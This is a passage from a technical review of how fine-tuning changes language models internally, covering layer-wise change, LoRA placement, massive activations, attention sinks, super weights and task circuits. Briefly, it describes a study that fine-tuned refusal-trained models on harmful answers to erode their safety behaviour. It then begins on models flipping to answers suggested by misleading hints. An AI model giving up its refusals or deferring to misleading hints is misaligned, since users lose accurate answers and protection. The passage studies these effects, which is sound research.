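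A slope that survives is also hard to interpret, because changes accumulate in the residual stream. The activations after layer 12 reflect weight changes in all 12 layers, while those after layer 2 reflect changes in only two. Equal updates to every layer could therefore produce a rising profile, even if no layer had a special role. In one condition, Billa froze the lower half of BERT-base and trained the rest on masked-word prediction. At 40% of the depth, inside the frozen half, the activations still moved by 0.09, compared with 0.11 in the standard run, probably because the embeddings below were free to change. Because a layer's activations can change while its weights stay fixed, a depth profile alone cannot locate what the model learned.

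### The best layers to train

Billa tested whether the layers that change most are also the most useful to train by placing LoRA matrices only in those layers and comparing the results with those from randomly chosen layers, using the same number of trainable parameters. In Mamba-130M, the most-changed layers did better in five of six comparisons. In BERT-base, they did better for SimCSE but worse for masked-word prediction, with a final loss of 2.44 compared with 2.31 for random layers. Spreading the same number of parameters over all layers beat both choices in most cases.

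*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper separation between the layers that change most and those most useful for the task. It compared base models with their SFT versions, using Mistral-7B and the OLMo2 family from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Change again concentrated near the output. In OLMo2-32B, CKA similarity stayed above 0.98 through most of the network, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. In the paper's own fine-tuning of OLMo2-13B, the last layer's weights also moved about twice as far as those in the early layers.

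They then divided each model's layers into five equal segments and placed LoRA matrices in only some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% when they trained only the second segment from the input and 28% when they trained all five. OLMo2-13B scored 30% when they trained the three middle segments, 27% when they trained all five, and 22% when they trained only the first. When they divided OLMo2-13B into ten segments and used a different dataset, training the fifth segment gave the best score and training the last gave the worst.

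These results are compatible with Billa's because they measure different things. A depth profile measures how far activations moved when training could change the whole model, while a placement test measures what the model can learn when only certain layers are trained. If only the last fifth of the layers can change, those layers can use only what the frozen layers already compute, and it may be too late to add a missing step in a mathematics problem. A change in the middle layers can alter the input to every later layer, so a small change there may produce a large difference near the output. Even a model trained only in its middle layers could therefore show the most change in its last ones, which could be tested by measuring its depth profile.

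The evidence is weaker for small models. The improvements Zhao and colleagues report for middle layers come from models with at least 7 billion parameters. OLMo2-1B scored 13.5% when only the last segment was trained, compared with 19% when all layers were trained. This suggests that the last segment is a poor place to train, but it doesn't show which segment is best. Zhao and colleagues also exchanged blocks of layers between base and SFT models to establish a causal link, but in OLMo2-13B this changed accuracy on a general knowledge test by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. I would put little weight on effects that small.

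### Layers that change and layers that the task uses

A placement test shows where training works, but not which layers the fine-tuned model relies on. To study this, Li and colleagues trained each of their four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, with two datasets for each task. For every layer, they compared the change in attention patterns with the total EAP score of the layer's connections that ranked among the top 400 in the whole model. Those 400 connections were enough to keep at least 90% of the model's performance.

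The important connections lay in relatively few layers. To measure this, they converted the layer totals into shares p that add up to one, and computed a normalised entropy over the L layers:

$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}p_\ell\log p_\ell$$

The evenness measure is 1 if every layer has the same share and 0 if one layer has everything. For the EAP scores, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, which in a 12-layer model is about as concentrated as an even spread over three to six layers. Attention changes were spread more evenly, and the layers where they were largest did not necessarily have the highest EAP scores. Measured by CKA, the largest changes were in the last tenth of the layers in all four models, as in Billa's results.

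Li and colleagues conclude that change and causal importance are only weakly correlated, but they give no correlation coefficient for this comparison. The entropies can't replace one, because two distributions can peak in the same layer even if one is much broader than the other. An EAP score also belongs to a connection, which usually joins two layers, so each layer's total depends on which end the score counts towards.

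A mismatch between the layers that change most and those with high EAP scores would be unsurprising, because EAP finds all the components that the fine-tuned model uses, including those that already did the same work in the base model. If fine-tuning preserves a mechanism, its layers can have high scores and hardly change. Testing whether the changed layers produce the improvement would require intervening on the changes, such as by restoring one layer's base weights at a time and measuring how much of the improvement disappears.

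The choice of method also affects which components appear important. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compares six circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The results were checked against 15 of the attention heads that earlier work had identified for this task. EAP recovered 60% of these heads among its top components. Contextual decomposition recovered none, and 12 of its top 15 components were MLP layers. Yet on two tests of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00, while EAP's scored 1.00 and 0.88. A different method could therefore have given Li and colleagues a different distribution over layers.

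In Li and colleagues' logit-lens results, fine-tuning improved the scores mostly in later layers, and early layers scored poorly both before and after. They take this to mean that early layers hold little information about the task and that fine-tuning leaves the model's core abilities alone. But the results support only the claim that the answer becomes readable late, because the lens detects only what is already close to the answer words. An early layer might represent "tedious" as unfavourable without raising the score for "negative".

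### Damage between tasks that share components

Fine-tuning on one task often damages performance on another. Li and colleagues tested whether this damage is greater when the two tasks depend on the same components. In each model, they used 24 ordered pairs of dissimilar tasks, fine-tuning on the first task in each pair and testing on the second. Damage tended to rise with the overlap in EAP components (the correlation was 0.5 in GPT-2 Small).

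Overlap can also help. In Llama-3.2-1B, two sentiment datasets, Yelp and SST-2, shared about 40% of their top-ranked components, more than any pair of dissimilar tasks. Training on Yelp improved the score on SST-2 by 52%. Sharing components seems to make training on one task affect the other more, and the effect can be good if both tasks need similar answers.

The kind of task used for training also explains much of the damage. When Llama-3.2-1B learned sentiment classification, its performance on question answering and translation fell by 53 to 99%. In the other 16 pairs, where it learned one of those two tasks, the drop was only 2 to 29%. Average overlap was nearly the same in the two groups (29% and 28%). A model trained to answer every prompt with a sentiment label may stop producing translations regardless of which components the tasks share. Overlap still seems to matter within the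 second group, where its rank correlation with damage is about 0.5, calculated from the published values.

To test the causal role of shared components, Li and colleagues froze them while training on the first task, using nine combinations of model and task pair in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B. In all nine, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary full fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. This is better evidence than the correlation, but the experiment had no control that froze the same number of randomly chosen components. Freezing any part of a model limits how far it can move from its starting point, and so may reduce forgetting. A fair comparison also has to match performance on the first task, since a model usually forgets less when it hasn't learned the new task as well.

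CircuitKIT, a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, includes the opposite intervention, which trains only the weights that a circuit marks as important and freezes the rest. As a control, it trains a random selection of the same number of weights with the same recipe. Across their case studies, the results of circuit guidance were not always distinguishable from those of such matched baselines. If training a random set of weights teaches the model a task as well as training the circuit does, then finding the circuit has not identified where training needs to act. The circuit could still be a correct account of how the model performs the task, because changing other weights may alter what the circuit receives or how later layers use its output.

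### How many weights change, and in what pattern

Activations can change throughout a network even if training changes few of its weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network, even when it is free to update every weight. Some of this sparsity could come from rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a change much smaller than half a percent of a weight can round to nothing. An unchanged weight is therefore weak evidence that the weight was irrelevant to training.

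A sparse update is also different from a low-rank one. Changing only the diagonal of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of its entries, but the update can have rank 1,000. A rank-1 LoRA update can change every entry and still affect the output along only one direction. So the finding about RL does not imply that LoRA reproduces what RL does. Billa cites a 2024 measurement by Biderman and colleagues in which full fine-tuning produced updates with 10 to 100 times the effective rank of LoRA's.

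The intruder dimensions that *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found after LoRA training show how such updates combine with the original weights. Each is one of the ten leading singular vectors u′ of a fine-tuned matrix, and even its best match among all the original vectors is poor:

$$\max_i\,\lvert\cos(u',u_i)\rvert<\varepsilon$$

Here the uᵢ are the original singular vectors and ε is a chosen threshold. Suppose the original vectors are the axes of a four-dimensional space. If LoRA adds a strong component along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, the new leading vector will lie close to that direction. Its cosine with every axis will be about 0.5, so it won't match any of the original vectors.

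Four other variants of LoRA also produced intruder dimensions. These dimensions grew and changed direction as training continued, so an early checkpoint may understate how much LoRA has altered the spectrum, which is a reason to compare checkpoints as well as final models. But an intruder dimension is a property of a weight matrix, and it matters to a task only if the model's activations have a component along it and later layers use the result. Finding one is therefore not enough to show that fine-tuning created a new mechanism.

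## Bottlenecks that every input passes through: extreme activations, attention sinks, critical weights and compressed layers

Fine-tuning should change a bottleneck least when every training example depends on it. The clearest candidates form a chain that starts when an early layer writes a few very large values into the residual stream at the first token. Many attention heads then give that token most of their attention, and by one common measure the representations in the middle layers shrink to little more than one dimension. Removing just one or two of certain weights behind these values ruins the model's predictions. Researchers have studied this chain far more thoroughly than how fine-tuning changes it, especially in small models.

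### How one layer produces a massive activation

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four are massive. These always lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The two largest average 2,557 and −1,507, compared with a median magnitude of 0.2, and their standard deviation across texts is only about 5% of their size. Among smaller models, the GPT-2 family (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) has massive activations only at the first token, while Phi-2 (2.7 billion) also has them at punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "of".

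These values don't build up gradually. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to the MLP layer in layer 2. MLP layers in Llama models multiply two linear projections of their input together, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. For the tokens in question this function changes almost nothing, so each output is approximately a quadratic function of the normalised input h. In the massive dimensions, a single direction s of length one dominates this function:

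$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2$$

The constant λₖ is unusually large in these dimensions. Normalisation gives h a length of 64, the square root of the model's 4,096 dimensions. If h has a cosine of 0.9 with s, the squared term is 4,096 × 0.81, or about 3,300, whereas the term averages 1 for an h in a random direction. A token whose vector lines up with s therefore gets an output thousands of times larger than other tokens. The massive dimensions share almost the same s, which explains why they become large together and in a fixed ratio.

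Later layers add values to these dimensions that are roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activations persist in the residual stream. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers add values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations before the output.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same kind of abrupt start at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. There the learned scales of the normalisation step also contribute by enlarging the dimensions in which the first token is already strong. From that layer on, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input, even though the model has no special opening token and texts begin with different words.

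Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that the first token is a convenient place to store a constant because every training text has one and every later token can attend to it. Full stops and line breaks carry little meaning, so a model loses little by overwriting them.

### From a massive activation to an attention sink

Massive activations affect attention through the normalisation that precedes each layer's heads. A vector of 4,096 dimensions that contains the values 2,557 and −1,507 has a root mean square of about 46, almost regardless of its other values. The normalisation divides by this number, which leaves roughly 55 and −33 in the two massive dimensions and turns an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.004. After this step the first token has nearly the same vector in every text, whichever word it is.

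The heads compute their keys from this vector, so the first token's key is also nearly constant. In LLaMA2-7B, the attention scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, but their scores with the first token are slightly positive, and the softmax magnifies the difference. If the first token scores 1 and each of 20 other tokens scores −4, the first token receives 88% of the attention. The vector that a head copies from the first token is also nearly constant, so the head adds about the same thing at every position, as a bias term would.

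*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) interprets the sink as a way to nearly switch a head off. The value vector at the first token is close to zero, so a head that attends there adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The paper defines a layer's sink rate as the share of its heads whose average attention to the first token is at least 0.3. In six models, including Pythia-410M and Bloom-1.7B, the sink rate rose at the depth where the first token's vector became very long.

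In a test of whether the massive activation causes the sink, removing the output of LLaMA3-8B's first MLP layer at the opening token, while leaving its attention output in place, reduced the sink rate from its normal range of 0.85 to 1 to 0 at every depth. Pythia-410M builds up its massive activations in more than one layer. In models like this, removing a single layer's contribution has only a partial effect.

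A language model can work without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, which gave the heads a constant to attend to other than the tokens of the text. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that pretraining with a different normalisation scheme can also suppress massive activations while the attention sinks remain, with no loss in language modelling. Fine-tuning, however, starts from a finished model such as LLaMA3-8B, which has already adapted to the architecture it was pretrained with.

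### What breaks when the values are removed

Sun, Chen and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is the exponential of the average error per token, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect.

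Replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 texts had a very different result. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points. LLaMA2-13B behaved the same way. The model depends on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

Zeroing the massive activations would ruin both a base model and its fine-tuned copy. The equal damage would suggest that fine-tuning had preserved the mechanism, even if it had changed their constant values considerably. A sharper test is to replace these values in the fine-tuned model with the base model's averages. If performance holds, fine-tuning has left the values close enough to the originals for the later layers to use them.

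### Massive activations and sinks after fine-tuning

Sun, Chen and colleagues compared released checkpoints of LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B with their instruction-tuned chat versions, and found that the values and positions of massive activations were largely the same. The exception was Mixtral-8x7B, whose instruction-tuned version no longer had massive activations at line breaks. The comparison does not show which stage of training caused this change. All these models have at least 7 billion parameters.

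Mixtral's massive activations also depend on the input format. Putting a special opening token before the text shifted some of them to that token, although the weights were the same. Someone who compares the chat model given a template with the base model given plain text could mistake this shift for an effect of fine-tuning.

The positions may survive much heavier training. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have a massive activation in dimension 2070 of 4,096, and Sun, Chen and colleagues infer from this that Mixtral's training may have started from Mistral-7B. If it did, the massive activation stayed in the same dimension while the model grew several times larger.

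For small models, the best evidence comes from pretraining. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B through 143,000 training steps. Massive activations, sinks and compressed middle layers all appeared around step 1,000 and were still there at the end. Fine-tuning generally takes fewer steps at a lower learning rate, so it seems unlikely to remove structures that lasted through the other 99% of pretraining. But this is an inference, because fine-tuning also changes the kind of text the model trains on, which stayed the same throughout pretraining. Researchers could test it directly with little compute by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on several tasks and recording the location and size of its massive activations after each run.

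A fine-tuned model can also tolerate a weaker sink. Shi and colleagues took an SFT version of Qwen3-4B and masked the attention layers' input dimensions that had the largest normalisation scales, which weakened the sink without eliminating it. Without further training, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and from 86.7% to 87.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The gains are small, but they suggest that the sink's strength after pretraining isn't closely matched to what the model needs.

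Even if the sink token stays the same, fine-tuning may change when each head attends to it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, studied this in models of 8 to 14 billion parameters that developers had already trained to refuse dangerous requests. They fine-tuned these models on data with varying shares of harmful answers, so this is a controlled experiment. For each head h, they measured the average attention to the sink token on two sets of texts, one with harmful answers and one with refusals:

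$$d_h=\alpha_h(\text{harmful})-\alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

A positive difference means the head attends to the sink more on the harmful answers. In one series of runs with Lisa, an existing defence, the number of heads with a positive difference rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the data increased from zero to half.

That is a rise of only 5%, and the count does not reflect the size of each change, so a head that moves from −0.001 to 0.001 counts as much as one that changes completely. The sinks could therefore have stayed where they were while a modest number of heads came to respond differently to certain texts.

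Liu, Lin and colleagues also added a penalty on positive differences to the training objective. Harmful answers were on average 5.5 percentage points less frequent than with Lisa. However, the penalty requires the model to process harmful answers and refusals throughout training, so the improvement might come partly from that extra signal and not only from the sinks.

### Critical weights and neurons

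Massive activations originate in the weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the down-projection, the matrix an MLP layer uses to write to the residual stream, has unusually large entries for the massive dimensions. Yu and colleagues had earlier found that removing even one such entry can raise perplexity by orders of magnitude, and named these entries super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test on OLMo-1B, a model with fully public training data, and found that removing two of its 1.28 billion weights made its predictions useless.

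They also ran 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest activations in the down-projections. Only 58 weights did so on at least one passage, and nine of those did so on all 1,000.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons in 21 models. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and then switched off one more neuron at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Most of the neurons they found are outputs of the down-projection in the outermost layers. In the early layers, switching off such an output may simply prevent a massive activation from forming.

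The table shows how little had to be removed from small models to damage them. A model that guessed uniformly would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 128,000 for Llama-3.2, so some of these models did worse than uniform guessing.

| Model | Parts removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 neurons | 18.2 | 1,760,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 weights | 13.1 | 47,951 |
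| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 neurons | 17.7 | 1,580,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 neurons | 12.4 | 401 |
| Gemma-2B | 9 neurons | 12.6 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4 neurons | 13.4 | 379,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 5 neurons | 11.2 | 3,340 |

Testing one neuron at a time would have missed some critical neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, switching off any three of the four critical neurons left perplexity below 25, but switching off all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Any one of them is therefore enough to keep the model working. If fine-tuning weakened three of them, behaviour would hardly change, but the model would be far more fragile because it would depend on the fourth.

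Researchers also can't find these parts by size alone. Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights from Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and perplexity did not change. They conclude that not all models have super weights. But in the models where removal was disastrous, they used positions that Yu and colleagues had identified from activations, so the selection method could also explain the different results. Qin and colleagues' results show that a few neurons can still be critical in the instruction-tuned versions of these models.

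Qin and colleagues report that critical neurons stay in the same locations after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that switching them off still causes collapse. In their experiments, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct collapsed after they switched off seven neurons, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training that model further on reasoning examples, collapsed after only three. A fine-tuned model can therefore be less robust to losing critical neurons even if their locations haven't changed.

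Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared released medical models with the general models behind them, in the Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5 families. On 100 million tokens of medical articles per model, the medical and general versions activated similar shares of neurons in every layer. Switching off the top 1% of the neurons they had identified lowered medical test scores by 20% on average. The average drop was 63% for the top 5% and 93% for all the identified neurons. The loss grew as more of these ordinary neurons were switched off, whereas losing just four critical neurons can destroy performance at once. The averages pool several models, so they do not show whether medical tuning makes a model more or less resistant to such damage.

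Tanwar and colleagues also conclude that mostly the same neurons are active before and after tuning. They marked each neuron in a layer as active (1) or inactive (0) and measured the edit distance between the two models' strings of ones and zeros. But edit distance allows insertions and deletions, so it can make strings look more alike than a comparison position by position would. For example, 0101 and 1010 differ in all four positions, but their edit distance is only two, because deleting the first 0 of 0101 and adding a 0 at the end gives 1010. It would be more natural to count the positions that differ, since neuron 5 of a fine-tuned model corresponds to neuron 5 of its base model. That count would show an equal or larger change.

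### Why an indispensable weight can be a poor place to learn

Subramanian and colleagues tried training only these few critical weights, a potentially efficient way to fine-tune, and froze all the others. They tested this with OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions where guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

| What they trained | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
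| Nothing (base model) | 60.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 top-ranked weights | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| 4,096 top-ranked weights | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| The 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same matrices | 64.2% | not tested |
| LoRA on the same matrices | 68.8% | not tested |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 66.9% | 77.3% |

Training only the top-ranked weights lowered the error on the training examples but destroyed what the models already knew, and perplexity on held-out text rose drastically. Training the same number of random weights did no such damage, so the small number of weights can't be the reason.

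One explanation is that the model's output is more sensitive to changes in super weights than in ordinary weights. Suppose an ordinary weight multiplies an activation of size 1 and a super weight multiplies one of size 100. Changing each weight by 0.001 changes the first output by 0.001 and the second by 0.1. Near the best value, the error grows with the square of the change in output, so the same step increases the error 10,000 times as much for the super weight. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't compensate enough because it adjusts for the size of a weight's gradients but not for how far the weight can safely move. In these runs, the trained weights changed by 8% on average, and about a third of them changed by more than 10%, whereas LLaMA2-7B's massive activations normally vary by only about 5%. All the other weights were frozen, so they couldn't adapt to the change.

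Sensitivity explains the collapse, but a smaller learning rate might avoid it without making these weights useful, because a super weight helps to produce a value that is the same for every text. Changing the weight shifts that value for all questions at once, while learning to answer science questions requires changes that depend on the question. Constant shifts can still help a model learn. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Zaken and colleagues in which training only a model's bias terms was competitive on certain tasks. But those bias terms are spread through every layer, and a network can use many small constant shifts to change which neurons become active. One shared constant at the first token offers far fewer ways to do this.

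The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the sets of trained weights are much larger than the set of proven super weights. Only 58 positions produced the largest activations in OLMo-1B, so even the smallest set, of 100, must contain other weights. The paper also describes the selection as a ranking by size in one place and as based on activations in another. The experiment shows that training a group of exceptional weights fails, but it doesn't separate the effect of the few critical weights from that of the rest. Second, the random control is a single run on the 1-billion-parameter model. Ten runs of LoRA on the attention matrices averaged 62.9%, four points below the run in the table, so small differences between the successful methods mean little. This variation is far too small to explain the fall to 25%.

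The same study reports that super weights stayed stable under LoRA, but its main LoRA runs trained only attention matrices. Super weights lie in the MLP layers, so these runs could not have changed them. The runs do show that a model can learn the task while its super weights stay unchanged.

LoRA also doesn't seem to create new critical weights. Subramanian and colleagues found the 1,000 positions where a finished LoRA update was largest, then trained again with those positions frozen. Over three runs on OLMo-1B, accuracy was 62.8% with freezing and 62.7% without. In OLMo-7B, both versions ended below the base model's 73.3%, so the near-equal scores there are weak evidence about whether successful learning depends on those positions.

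### How one token compresses the middle layers

In the middle layers of many language models, the token vectors of a text appear to occupy very few dimensions. To measure this, researchers stack the vectors from one layer into a matrix X, with a row per token, and compute its singular values σ. Each singular value accounts for a share p of the total, and the entropy of these shares gives an effective number of dimensions D:

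$$p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2},\qquad H(X)=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j,\qquad D=2^{H(X)}$$

Suppose a text has four tokens whose vectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Each vector's share is 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits, and D is 4. If the first vector grows to length 100, its share becomes 10,000/10,003, the entropy falls to 0.004 bits, and D falls to about 1.003.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a massive activation must have this effect. The largest squared singular value is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all vectors v of length one. Choosing v to point along the first token's vector x₀ gives a lower bound:

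$$\sigma_1^2\;\ge\;\lVert x_0\rVert^2+\sum_{i\ne 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here θᵢ is the angle between token i and the first token. If x₀ is much longer than all the other vectors together, the first share is close to 1 whatever the other tokens contain. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured entropy was almost exactly the value this argument allows. In LLaMA3-8B, the entropy normally falls to 0.02 bits, but the intervention that removed the sink also kept it between 0.4 and 0.5 bits.

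This compression need not lose information. In the example, the other three tokens have not changed, and without the first token the entropy is 1.58 bits both before and after. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the middle layers remain informative. On 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts, some intermediate layer nearly always gave better vectors than the last layer, with average gains between 2% and 16%. The paper also reports that the drop in entropy arises mainly when a layer's output is added to the residual stream, and much less in the outputs themselves. This is consistent with the residual stream carrying a large value from layer to layer.

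Skean and colleagues compared released checkpoints of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math and found that the mathematics model had higher entropy, with less variation between examples. They take this to mean that training on step-by-step reasoning helps a model keep more context. But Qwen2.5-Math also went through additional pretraining on mathematics, so the difference can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

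A change at the first token would be a simpler explanation. If fine-tuning halved the length of the first token's vector in the example from 100 to 50, the entropy would rise from 0.004 to 0.015 bits, even if no other token changed. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to report the length of the first token's vector and the entropy of the remaining tokens separately.

Skean and colleagues compared Llama3-8B with two versions that other researchers had trained to produce vectors for whole texts. In the middle layers, the version trained without labels had higher entropy than the original, and the version with a further supervised stage had lower entropy. Both versions also allow tokens to attend to later tokens, which the original does not, so they differ from it in more than their training data. A controlled comparison in a small model would be especially useful, because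 the middle-layer dip in entropy is shallower in smaller Pythia models and fine-tuning might affect it differently there.

### Outlier dimensions and measures of change

An outlier dimension has large values at many tokens, whereas a massive activation occurs at only a few. Sun, Chen and colleagues used a definition by Dettmers and colleagues, which counts a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the tokens. They found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. Other researchers use "outlier" more broadly, and have found outlier weights in the normalisation steps of GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B that are also critical. The one in LLaMA2-13B belongs to dimension 2100, which has a massive activation.

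A few extreme dimensions can distort measures of how much fine-tuning changes a model. Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that some dimensions in GPT-2's second-to-last layer reach values up to 3,000 and dominate several standard similarity measures. This may affect Billa's depth profiles, because he averaged the activations over each text's tokens before comparing models. A value of 3,000 at the first token adds 150 to the average of a 20-token text and 100 to that of a 30-token text, so the averages would differ mainly because of text length. As long as fine-tuning preserved the massive activation, CKA would stay close to 1 even if the rest of the layer had changed.

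Massive activations disappear in the last layer, so CKA would register more of the other changes there than in earlier layers. This could partly explain why the last layer's share of the change in GPT-2 medium was much larger by CKA than by Procrustes distance, which gives less weight to the largest components. Repeating the measurement without the first token would show how much of the contrast between layers is real.

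## Task circuits: when fine-tuning reuses them and when it rewires them

Training can more easily change a circuit used for a single task than a bottleneck that every input passes through, but studies disagree about what fine-tuning does to such circuits. The first detailed comparisons found that fine-tuned models used the same circuits as the base model, with better results. Later studies, mostly of tasks the base model did badly, found that fine-tuning changed many of the connections within a circuit.

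### The same heads, with better accuracy

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how LLaMA-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt places objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ends with a question such as "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and random guessing among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy. The object comes before the box in the description but after it in the question, so the model can't succeed just by finding the longest stretch of matching text and copying the word that follows.

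"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" compares LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions on questions about which object is in which box. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations shared by users. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning. Although arithmetic doesn't involve tracking objects in boxes, both arithmetic models answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for LLaMA-7B.

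To find the circuit in LLaMA-7B, the team used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. The replacement activations came from a prompt with other boxes and objects, and the score was the relative change in the probability p of the correct answer:

$$s=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

If patching one path lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is −0.75. The search began with the heads that act directly on the answer and worked backwards along the paths with the most negative scores. After pruning, 72 of the model's 1,024 attention heads remained, in four groups. The circuit also includes every MLP layer.

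In the example, heads at the "F" in the description collect information about that part of the text. Heads at the "F" in the question retrieve it, and another group moves it to the last token. There, the largest group uses it to attend to "apple" and copy the word into the answer. By changing one aspect of the prompt at a time, the team found that the heads pass along the position of the right box in the list, rather than the letter "F" or the word "apple". The groups had the same roles in all four models.

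Prakash and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model still relied on the same heads by replacing the output of each remaining head with its average. Faithfulness is the model's accuracy after this replacement divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Only the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
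| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1%. Goat did better with only the 72 heads than LLaMA-7B did with all of its heads, so arithmetic training seems to have strengthened the original circuit. But the 72 heads account for only 7 of the 16 percentage points Goat gained, and the rest requires other heads. Some of the 7 points may come from the MLP layers, which the test left in place.

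When the team searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The overlap (shared heads divided by heads in either circuit) is at most 72/175, or 0.41. That falls between Pandere and colleagues' two thresholds, so the best-known case of reuse would count as neither the same circuit nor a new one. The size of a circuit also depends on the cut-offs used in the search, so some of the 103 extra heads may have performed the same function more weakly in LLaMA-7B.

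Prakash and colleagues found more direct evidence of strengthening when they copied the activations of circuit components from the fine-tuned models into LLaMA-7B, which raised its accuracy. They traced most of the improvement to better information about position, which helps the last group of heads attend to the correct object. LLaMA-7B's later layers could use the improved activations without further training, so fine-tuning probably didn't greatly change how the model encodes position.

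Jain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time using synthetic tasks. The old ability often survived under a thin wrapper and returned after a little more training. Gupta and colleagues cite a similar result for DPO, which routed around a pretrained ability and left it in place. In these cases fine-tuning bypassed the old ability, whereas Goat still depends on its old circuit. In both kinds of case, though, fine-tuning builds on what the base model already has.

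The letter-counting task also favoured reuse, because a network could get the new count by adding a constant to the old one, without building a second counter.

### Misleading hints before and after alignment

People often blame fine-tuning when a model follows misleading hints. Gupta and colleagues used four types of hint in multiple-choice questions: a user's suggestion, an invented earlier reply in which the model chose the wrong option, an irrelevant fact about that option, and an example that gives the same question a wrong answer. A "flip" is a change from the correct answer to the hinted one.

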